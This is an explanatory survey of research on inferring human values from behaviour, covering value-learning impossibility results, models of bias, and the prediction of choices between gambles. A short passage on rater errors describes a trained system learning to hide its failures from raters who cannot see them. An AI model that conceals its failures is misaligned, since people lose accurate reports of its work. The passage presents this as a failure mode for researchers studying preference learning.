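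Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions. For example, the laws could do nothing while the "initial conditions" list every event in history. That account is at most slightly longer than the shortest one, and physics is also complicated and unfinished, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. Inferring values is different because physicists see the same laws act on many different conditions, while an observer of Nadia sees one policy and never sees the reward function that went into it. Also, physicists who only want to predict events can tolerate a strange division into laws and conditions, whereas a machine that acts on the reward function needs the correct division.

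Choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour may sometimes even lead us to judge them well. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. One explanation is that he does care but has several odd failings that keep him from giving more. A simpler one is that he wants to look generous. Many people would accept the simpler explanation. Others would find it unfair to a man who is merely weak, and nothing in his behaviour can show that they are wrong.

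### Changing the measure of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The difference between any two languages is at most the length of a description of one in the other, but that length can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result is false in some languages. For example, a designer could make "0" stand for the reasonable pair and give every other pair a very long name.

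But to write that language, the designer would already have to know the reasonable pair, so the language would itself be a content-specific prior. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic steps, such as applying a planner to a reward function or inserting a minus sign, take at most c bits. They call a language reasonable if c is intuitively small, though they acknowledge that there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable. The requirement is mild, since ordinary programming languages can express these steps in a line or two. But the theorem is convincing only to someone who accepts that c is small compared with the differences in length that matter.

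It feels easy to tell what other people want. A human observer already has concepts of wanting, trying and slipping up, so the reasonable account of Nadia seems short, but it could still be very long in a programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people exercise without effort can be extremely hard to program.

Another proposal is to penalise programs that run slowly. This does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs the person's policy only once and is as fast as the policy. The greedy pair seems more vulnerable because its planner runs the whole policy again for each available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that this pair also becomes fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and detect that the function only wraps a policy.

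Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function does not work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three standard cases. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a pair can then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity in whatever proportion the rule requires. They add that most such suggestions they have heard come from a wish to escape the result, not from an understanding of planners and rewards.

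### Looking inside the person

A policy leaves out much about a person, including how her brain works. A learner could look for the simplest account of Nadia's whole body, not only of her choices. The simplest account of her brain might contain a part that represents what she wants. The indifferent planner would then be a false description of her, since her brain doesn't work from a list of everything she will ever do.

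Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could help, and illustrate it with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. She wins unless Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he is playing very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which settles the bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. In this hand, one reward function is the exact negative of the other.

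Her algorithm could show which is true. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. But the two are easy to tell apart only because the programmer has labelled the variables "cards", "Bob's behaviour" and "chance of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so a learner reading a brain would need some way to work out which activity stands for a belief about winning. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning.

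Even a fully labelled algorithm may not be enough to show what an agent values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a 2017 essay with an earlier version of the argument, describes a machine that keeps pressing button 0. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the machine switches to button 1, and another press of X switches it back. After a set number of turns it shuts off. This whole algorithm fits three interpretations. The machine may want to press button 0, with X acting like forced brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from an unwelcome obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

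A defender of brain-reading could fairly object that this machine is too simple to want anything. A person also has memories, expectations, pain and regret, which might settle questions that the buttons leave open. So the example shows that knowing the mechanism does not always reveal the reward, but not whether it would in a human. The essay acknowledges that an observer might learn more from the brain's wiring, given extra assumptions.

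The shortest account of a brain might describe cells and signals, or a dozen interacting systems, rather than a planner and a reward function. Someone would still have to decide which of those parts a machine should serve and which it should correct. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz raises a related difficulty in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, arguing that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits the evidence equally well but divides the agent into different parts.

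### Evolution and measures of agency

If natural selection shaped the brain, evolutionary history might show what the brain is for. Some psychologists explain apparent biases as good solutions for a mind with limited time and energy in the environment of human ancestors. Such explanations could yield a principled prior over planners. But Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hoped to learn. A machine that accepted this answer would treat a couple's use of contraception as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann object on the same ground and add that reconstructing the problems our ancestors faced looks extremely difficult.

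Other researchers have tried to define formally when a system has goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* follows rules that link inputs to outputs. An *agent* pursues a goal, choosing a best action most of the time and another action at some error rate. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

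P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to one. Here the method seems to do what Armstrong and Mindermann call impossible, since it finds a goal and treats the detours as errors.

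It can do so because Orseau and colleagues specified in advance what goals and errors look like. The only possible goals were the four balloons, and errors occurred at random. Another run shows how much these choices matter. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation was overwhelmingly favoured if it allowed changes of goal, but otherwise the device explanation was favoured by about a trillion to one. The error rate could also be anything up to 100%, so the possible agents included one that wants the blue balloon and always steps the wrong way. Orseau and colleagues describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior.

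They also note a limit on using the most general simplicity prior for devices. Any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding an interpreter, a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The interpreter has a fixed length, so no amount of observed behaviour can favour the agent explanation over the device explanation by more than a fixed factor. The indifferent planner relies on the same fact.

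Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, has proposed a score that copes better with degenerate rewards. Roughly, a reward function scores well if very few random policies would earn as much reward as the person does, and it loses points for length. A reward that is always zero gains no points, because every policy does as well as Nadia's. A reward for doing whatever she does makes her policy unbeatable, but it takes about as many bits to write down as the policy, which cancels the gain. The negative of her real reward function scores badly because most random policies would earn more of it than hers.

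This relies on the assumption that people get what they want much more often than they would by chance. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is about how people choose and does not follow from simplicity. The score is also unreliable when people make regular mistakes. If a woman buys a lottery ticket every week because she misjudges the odds, adding a love of lottery tickets to her reward function makes her look more successful and lengthens its description by only a few bits, so her mistake is counted as one of her values.

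### How much has to be assumed

The learner lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a claim about people's rewards or rationality that separates values from mistakes and does not follow from behaviour. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption because it ignores systematic bias, and simplicity is too weak, but they see many possible assumptions in between. They hope that a few modest ones will let a learner infer the rest from data.

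The learner needs only one assumption to rule out the minus sign, which is that people usually pick what they like better. Then β is positive and Nadia prefers tea. But some pairs of planner and reward function satisfy this assumption and still get her preference wrong. In one such pair, she chooses well in everything except hot drinks, where she tends to pick what she likes less. Simplicity is of some help here, because if it takes 20 bits to write this exception into the planner and the reward function, the pair without it starts out about a million times as probable.

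People have systematic failings, so an accurate account of them has to contain some exceptions. If seeing a high number makes someone pay more for chocolate, the learner can record either a bias in the planner or, in the reward function, a taste for paying more after seeing a high number. The two entries are about the same length and predict the same purchases, but almost everyone would call the effect a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation, though these assumptions may or may not be innate.

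How much help a learner needs therefore depends on how many such verdicts one principle can cover. One natural principle is that a choice is a mistake if the person would take it back after thinking it over. This works well for anchoring, since hardly anyone would defend paying more because of their social security number. It works less well for Slovic and Tversky's gamblers, some of whom changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. For them, the principle also has to specify which arguments they should hear.

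## Whether people's mistakes can be learned from data

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can separate people's values from their mistakes only if it assumes something about how they choose or what they want. Researchers can describe particular biases in advance and have the learner estimate their strength. They can train a neural network to imitate the whole process by which people turn values into choices. Or they can show the learner people whose values are already known, so that it learns to infer values directly from behaviour.

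### Writing the biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two kinds of mistake into the planner, false belief and *hyperbolic discounting*. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience.

Suppose a woman sets out for a vegetarian café that is worth 10 to her, and her route passes a doughnut shop worth 6. At the start, the café is six steps away and the doughnuts are four. With k = 1, their discounted values are 10/7 ≈ 1.43 and 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she stops for doughnuts. A constant discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because each step forward raises both values in the same proportion.

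With these numbers, an observer who knows that people discount in this way can tell from one walk that the café is worth between 8.4 and 18 to the woman. Her choice of route gives the lower bound, and her giving in gives the upper bound. An observer who assumes a constant γ would have to treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues also allow for *sophisticated* planners, who foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it.

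Their program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, gives them equal probability within fixed limits, and updates by Bayes' rule. In one test, its data showed a person choosing doughnuts on two walks and the café on one. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

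Evans and colleagues compared this with the judgement of 50 people, 54% of whom also thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut detour, but they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. Without those walks, and without being told that the walker knew the area, people more often thought the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop or particularly liked the one they visited. These experiments test whether the program agrees with human observers, who could also be wrong about the walker.

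More recent work fits such models to real behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number depends on the situation. They fitted this model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The action it rated most likely matched the person's action 64.7% of the time on the road and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method with unlimited foresight. The two methods inferred similar rewards, so the improvement seems to come from a better account of how people plan rather than of what they want.

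A model that assumes the wrong human bias can be worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, as people generally do. A learner that accounts only for impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

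### How much a wrong decision rule costs

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong decision rules a learner can assume and still infer the right reward. They assume unlimited data and a fixed environment, and judge the learned reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

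A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the weaker standard as long as people, in every state, take the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. This condition allows for many kinds of error, but not for someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't, because her most frequent action is not her best one.

The stronger standard allows the learner to be wrong only about the value of β, which must be the same in every decision. Suppose Nadia cooks on 60% of evenings, skips dinner on 30% and orders a takeaway on 10%, because she tends to forget that she can order. The learner correctly infers that she likes cooking best, but wrongly infers that she would rather go hungry than have a takeaway. A machine that relied on this inference and could not cook would let her go hungry instead of ordering her a takeaway.

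Other standard rules are less robust to error. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, can meet the stronger standard only if any error it makes is about the amount of noise. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee under any error.

Errors about discounting and the environment are more serious because they undermine nearly every model. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor removes even the weaker guarantee for any behavioural model that is insensitive to potential shaping, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. Wrong outcome probabilities likewise remove it for any model that is insensitive to S′-redistribution. All the standard models are insensitive to both.

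The cake lover from the earlier example shows how this happens. She prefers the 50% button, worth 5 to her, to the safe option, worth 4. An observer that thinks the button gives cake 70% of the time will infer that cake is worth only 5/0.7 ≈ 7.1 to her instead of 10. Once it learns the real odds, it will value the button at about 3.6 and take the safe option, although she still prefers the button.

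False beliefs cause the opposite error. If the person is the one who wrongly believes the chance is 70%, and cake is worth 7.1 to her, she should take the safe option. But an observer who assumes she knows the odds will think cake is worth 10 to her and keep pressing the button for her.

These theorems require exactly the right optimal policies, a stricter standard than most uses need. An observer who put the odds at 60% would infer that cake is worth 8.3, value the real button at about 4.2, and still choose correctly. Skalse and Abate presume that nearly correct discounting and odds will give similar policies, but their 2023 analysis does not cover that case.

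When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved this in 2023, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites their proof.

A simpler case with two actions shows how that is possible. Suppose Nadia has a severe peanut allergy but misreads one label in a hundred. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will infer that avoiding peanuts is worth log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 to her, about as much as an evening of cooking. The true value could be a thousand times higher, and with that value the rule would still mispredict only one meal in a hundred.

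The damage is limited if people's choices respond clearly to differences in reward. Suppose that, over the relevant range, each extra unit of reward raises the probability of choosing an option by at least m, and that the model's probabilities are wrong by at most ε. Then

error in the inferred reward ≤ ε / m

When Nadia cooks on 65% of evenings, m is about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point shifts the inferred reward by about 0.04. When she avoids something almost every time, m is close to zero and the bound is useless. People rarely choose against the things they care about most, so learners are most easily misled about those things.

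Known mistakes can even help an observer infer what a person prefers. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person near a hole who could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer that knows she is an optimist learns more from her. Skalse and Abate report that experiments by Chan and colleagues also confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

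### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could work out the biases for itself. Their 2019 experiments used simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or impatient in either the naive or the sophisticated way. Each of these six kinds also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

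The planner was a neural network with a structure suited to planning. It took a map and a set of rewards and produced a policy. The researchers could train it on known rewards to imitate a person's policies, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched what the person did.

Throughout, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This does not rule out the minus sign, so they tried two further assumptions:

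- **Some rewards are known.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 maps with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
- **People are close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate a simulated perfect planner. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 maps with no known rewards.

To score each method, the researchers planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the possible true reward this earned. On average, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method that assumed near-optimality scored 86.4%. The same network with a fixed planner scored 79.7% when it assumed the Boltzmann rule and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality. Learning the biases therefore beat assuming a wrong planner by roughly 7 to 22 points.

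When the researchers dropped the assumption of near-optimality and let the network learn everything from scratch, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version was better at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions on new maps, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimality. It had learned a combination of planner and rewards that fitted people's behaviour but was almost unrelated to what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this outcome, and here a working program produced it.

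Shah and colleagues were cautious about their gains because the network planned imprecisely. For a person who was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, which is true for most of the noise-free people. But the exact algorithm assumed optimal behaviour, and it recovered less than 9% of the reward for people who followed the Boltzmann rule. Averaged over all twelve kinds of people, it scored 71.9%, well below the learned planners.

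The weakness of the 2019 networks is little evidence of what better ones could do, but better networks would still need the assumptions. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also stronger than it looks. Someone may be careful with money but careless with her health, and using a planner learned from her spending to infer her values from her diet would then give wrong results.

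### Learning from people whose rewards are known

Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it, and train a network to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour, without using a planner. In principle, the behaviour can be anything that carries information about the goal, including gestures.

They prove that, with enough examples, the predicted reward approaches the average of the rewards that could lie behind the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This average is enough for making decisions, because the total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way:

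average return of a policy over all possible rewards = return of that policy under the average reward

A learner that maximises the average reward therefore does as well as anyone could with the same evidence, but it may still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose that 80% of the people in the examples who press the 50% button love cake, valuing it at 10 and getting nothing at 0, while the other 20% have the opposite tastes. For a new person who presses the button, the learner will value cake at 8 and getting nothing at 2. If the button starts giving cake 90% of the time, the learner will keep pressing it. That is the best choice given the evidence, but it is wrong for the one person in five who would rather get nothing.

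The examples therefore supply both kinds of content-specific prior, by showing the learner how people with given rewards behave and which rewards are common. The guarantee holds only if the new people come from the same population and make the same kinds of mistake. The network must also be able to represent the right answer, and training must find it.

In experiments with a simulated robot arm, the training data covered 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states for each. In one set of tasks, the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrator reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

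The method also worked well when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, even when that was the mirror image of the goal. The labels show that these demonstrators want the opposite of what they reach for, so the method can correct for the reversal. Random errors did more harm because they destroy information about the goal.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested a version of their method on Shah and colleagues' grids. It recovered nearly all of the reward for every kind of simulated person, and matched or beat the learned planner in every case. They suggest this is because their method never has to imitate the person's planning and then work backwards. The method has no built-in knowledge of planning, so it comes close to the general-purpose learner that optimists hope for.

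But the labels came from simulators, where the researchers had written the rewards themselves. Nobody has a list of real people's rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating them from ratings, preferences or facial expressions, and call this an open problem. These are also kinds of behaviour, which someone has to interpret before they can serve as labels.

Gaps in the labels also caused failures. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, it sometimes found places where the inferred reward was high and the true reward was not. On the harder task, with demonstrators who circled the wrong spot, reducing the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each cut progress towards the goal from 78% to 2%.

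### People who are learning or never get it right

All these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film.

The analysis starts with a weak assumption, called *no regret*, that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find the best option simply by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. If every choice takes place in the same state and the person's total shortfall after T choices is f(T), the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T).

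No observer can be sure of learning more than this, because a person who settles on thrillers may think comedies are almost as good or hate them, and her later choices look the same either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inferring the rewards themselves, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's average error never shrinks.

The observer can do better under a stronger assumption, that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and that her estimates of the rewards approach the true values fast enough. The observer can then count how often she has chosen each option so far and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Her early, uninformed choices matter less and less, so the observer's average error shrinks to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, similar guarantees under some other measures of error.

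Other people never become optimal, but Kim and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes recover suitable rewards even if nobody comes close to the best behaviour. Their method uses demonstrators with stated limits on their errors, and these limits have to be both true and tight. If Nadia always orders a takeaway worth 4 and the learner knows that she falls at most 0.6 short of the best, cooking can be worth at most 4.6. If the stated limit were 6, cooking could be worth up to 10, and the learner would learn much less from her behaviour.

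Under suitable conditions, enough demonstrators whose errors come close to their stated limits can rule out every reward under which the best policy would score badly. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where those limits are enough to recover the right answer, but two common methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. One fits a maximum-entropy model to all the demonstrators together, and the other fits a Bradley–Terry model to rankings of them.

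However, saying how far someone falls short of the best requires knowing something about what is best. A teacher can grade students' chess because the goal of chess is known, but it is harder to see who could grade how well Nadia lives by her own values.

### Mistakes that only an intervention reveals

Some biases never show up in ordinary behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices.

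Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal on 40% of visits, and Nadia has a bias that makes half of the bad meals seem good. To her, 40% + ½ × 60% = 70% of the meals seem good. Biechy and colleagues prove that, however many of her choices we observe, we can't distinguish her from an unbiased person whose restaurant really is good 70% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way.

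*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it depends on what the person expects, and it can be more harmful. In their model, a user with this bias has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever, because each bad result looks like a good one. An intervention can reveal this bias, but whether watching alone can do so is an open question.

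The observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row. Suppose Nadia is as confident in the restaurant as if she had eaten 18 good meals and 2 bad ones there, and the observer arranges 20 bad meals. If she is unbiased, her estimate of the restaurant falls from 90% to 18/40 = 45%, and she is likely to go elsewhere. If she perceives every bad meal as good, her estimate rises to 38/40 = 95%, and she goes back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can reduce the chance of misjudging her to any chosen level, provided she is confident enough to begin with.

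The same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on expectations. If Nadia's only fault is that she overlooks some of the good meals, she perceives the forced bad ones correctly and reacts like anyone else. Another drawback is that someone has to eat the bad meals. Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version in which the observer never overrides the user's choices.

More fundamentally, the observer has to know in advance which two planners it is comparing, and that the actual result is what counts. If Nadia enjoys the meals because she expected to, she may not be making a mistake. The observer cannot tell from her return visits after 20 bad meals whether a machine should respect her enjoyment or correct it.

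A learner could also ask a person what she values. Questions can cover situations she has never faced and avoid some of the errors that affect her actions. For example, a smoker who answers a questionnaire between cigarettes may not feel the craving that makes her smoke. But her answers are also behaviour, and a planner that ignores her values can reproduce those answers as easily as her smoking.

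To use her answers, the learner needs an assumption about how reliable they are. Suppose it starts with even odds that she wants to smoke. Under its model, her daily smoking is 20 times as likely if she wants to smoke, and her statement that she wants to quit is 30 times as likely if she doesn't. If the two are independent given what she wants, the learner will put the odds at 3 to 2 that she doesn't want to smoke. If her statement is only 10 times as likely, the odds will be 2 to 1 that she does. Researchers could estimate such numbers from people whose wishes they already know, but that again requires labels.

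### Comparisons from raters who disagree or see too little

Preference learning has the same difficulty. The usual method fits one set of scores to comparisons from many raters, which amounts to assuming that the raters share one reward function and that their judgments differ only by noise.

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 2 more than answer B, the other 40% value B at 5 more than A, and each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The first group prefers A in 88% of comparisons and the second in 0.7%, so A wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 53% of all comparisons. The fitted scores therefore put A ahead by log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12, which matches neither group's preference. The average of the raters' own values puts B ahead by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

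The method treats a strong disagreement as a weak agreement. A learner that records who made each comparison can detect the disagreement by fitting separate scores for each person, but it still needs a rule for combining those scores. The average in this example assumes that one unit of score means the same for every rater, and the learner cannot confirm this from choices unless it knows each rater's β.

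Raters can also be wrong about what they are judging. Suppose two programs each fail on 30% of tasks, but one reports its failures and the other hides them. A correct result is worth 10 and a failure 0. A rater who assumes that every result without a reported failure is correct will give the first program an average score of 7 and the second 10, and a system trained on her comparisons will learn to hide failures. If she knew about the hiding, she would value each of the second program's results at 7, and the two programs would have the same average score.

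A learner can correct for a rater's mistakes only if it knows what the rater believed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories: Disentangling Goals from Beliefs* (2024) concerns this problem, which arises whenever raters compare fragments of behaviour. Suppose Nadia compares a clip of an evening spent cooking, worth 1 to her, with a clip of a takeaway, worth 4. She may prefer the cooking because she expects it to provide a lunch the next day, worth 4 but discounted by a factor of 0.9 for the delay, which brings the total for cooking to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A learner that counts only what is in the clips will conclude that the evening of cooking is worth 0.6 more than the takeaway, when it is worth 3 less. If her colleagues have been eating half of her lunches without her knowledge, cooking is really worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in total, and her preference is a mistake because the takeaway is worth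 more.

### The assumption behind each method

None of these methods succeeds just by favouring simple explanations. The methods that assume least about how people plan rely most on being given information about what some people want.

| Method | What it learns from data | The assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: biases written into the model | Tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise | The listed biases include the ones people have |
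| Shah and colleagues: no known rewards | The planner and the rewards | People plan alike on similar tasks and are close to optimal |
| Shah and colleagues: some known rewards | The planner, then the remaining rewards | People plan alike on similar tasks, and the known rewards are correct |
| Schwarzer and colleagues: labelled behaviour | How behaviour indicates rewards | The labels are correct, and new people resemble the labelled ones |
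| Abdel Sadek and colleagues: people still learning | The best option, or all the rewards | Choices approach the best one, or approach the Boltzmann rule with a known β |
| Kim and colleagues: imperfect demonstrators | A set of possible rewards | The stated limits on people's errors are true and tight |
| Biechy and colleagues: forced failures | Whether a person has confirmation bias | The form of the bias is known, and actual results are what counts |
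| Pooled comparisons | Differences in reward | Raters share one reward function and know what they are judging |

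## How general learners compare with learners given a theory

Researchers have compared general learners with learners given a built-in theory on two tasks where the answers are easy to check: predicting people's choices between gambles and learning grammar. In both, the theory helps most when data are scarce. An optimist about value learning might therefore expect enough data to replace the assumptions about people that every method has needed so far.

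### Predicting choices between gambles

Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the bet costs nothing on average. *Expected utility theory* explains such choices by giving each outcome a value, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also allows people to distort the probabilities:

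V = Σ π(p) × v(x), summed over all outcomes

Here v(x) is the value a person puts on a gain or loss x, and π(p) is the weight she gives to an outcome with probability p. A newer model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), combines a gamble's average payoff with the effects of four tendencies, including expecting the worst outcome and avoiding regret.

General methods did badly on data from a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. The data covered only 150 problems, 90 for training and 60 for testing. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) report results for a neural network given only the payoffs and probabilities. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST.

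A second competition, in 2018, had 210 problems for training and 60 new ones for testing. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*). Each entry's score was the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The theory-free entry scored 15. The winner, which fed BEAST's predictions and its component tendencies into a general learning algorithm, scored 24. An entry with no machine learning came second with 23.

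Bourgin and colleagues combined the two approaches in another way. They used BEAST to predict choices in about 100,000 invented problems, trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions, and then adjusted the network slightly to fit real choices. The network started with BEAST's account of how people choose but could depart from it. They call this starting point a *cognitive model prior*, a clear example of a prior about minds. This method reduced the typical error on the 2015 problems to 7 points.

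They then collected a much larger data set, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks, with and without the prior, on increasingly large shares of the rest.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in average squared error due to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
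| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With about a hundred problems, the prior cut the error by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.016. With all of them, it made almost no difference to the error, but the network still trained faster.

The benefit of a theory shrinks as the learner observes more people, because their behaviour increasingly outweighs the theory's prediction. Suppose a theory predicts that 70% of people will take a gamble, the true share is 50%, and the learner gives the theory as much weight as ten observed people. After ten people, half of whom take the gamble, the learner's estimate is (10 × 70% + 10 × 50%) / 20 = 60%. After 990 people, half of whom take it, the estimate is 50.2%. A good theory reduces the amount of data the learner needs, and a bad one increases it.

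In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared theories of how people choose between gambles across 9,831 problems. For each theory, they used neural networks to search for the version that best fitted people's choices, then counted how often that version favoured the gamble most people chose in new problems.

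| Model | What it can represent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any values for outcomes | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any values, and any distortion of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two sets of values and two distortions, weighted according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Almost any pattern of choice | 84.81% |

Theories written by researchers outperformed networks on datasets the size of those in earlier experiments, but networks did better with more data. The unconstrained network did better largely because it learned a pattern that the classic theories leave out, which is that the value people put on one gamble depends on what the other offers. Peterson and colleagues used this pattern to build the mixture of theories, which predicted new problems about as well as the network and needed less data.

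The gap between the simplest model and the best was only 3.4 percentage points. Even on large data sets, it is not clear that theory-free learners predict better. Plonsky and colleagues have since reported that the winning model from 2018, now called BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning on such data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) concludes that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly. However, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports that a deep network outperformed the leading theories on more than 90,000 decisions in strategic games.

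### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) extends the approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. It describes Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all described in words. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models. It also generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and entirely new domains.

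Centaur has no hand-written theory of choice, but the language model it is built on had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people do and why. Centaur's success therefore does not show what a learner could work out from choices alone.

Critics dispute whether Centaur models thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and might be able to model any behavioural data, including data that did not come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone could make a system that thinks appear equivalent to one that doesn't.

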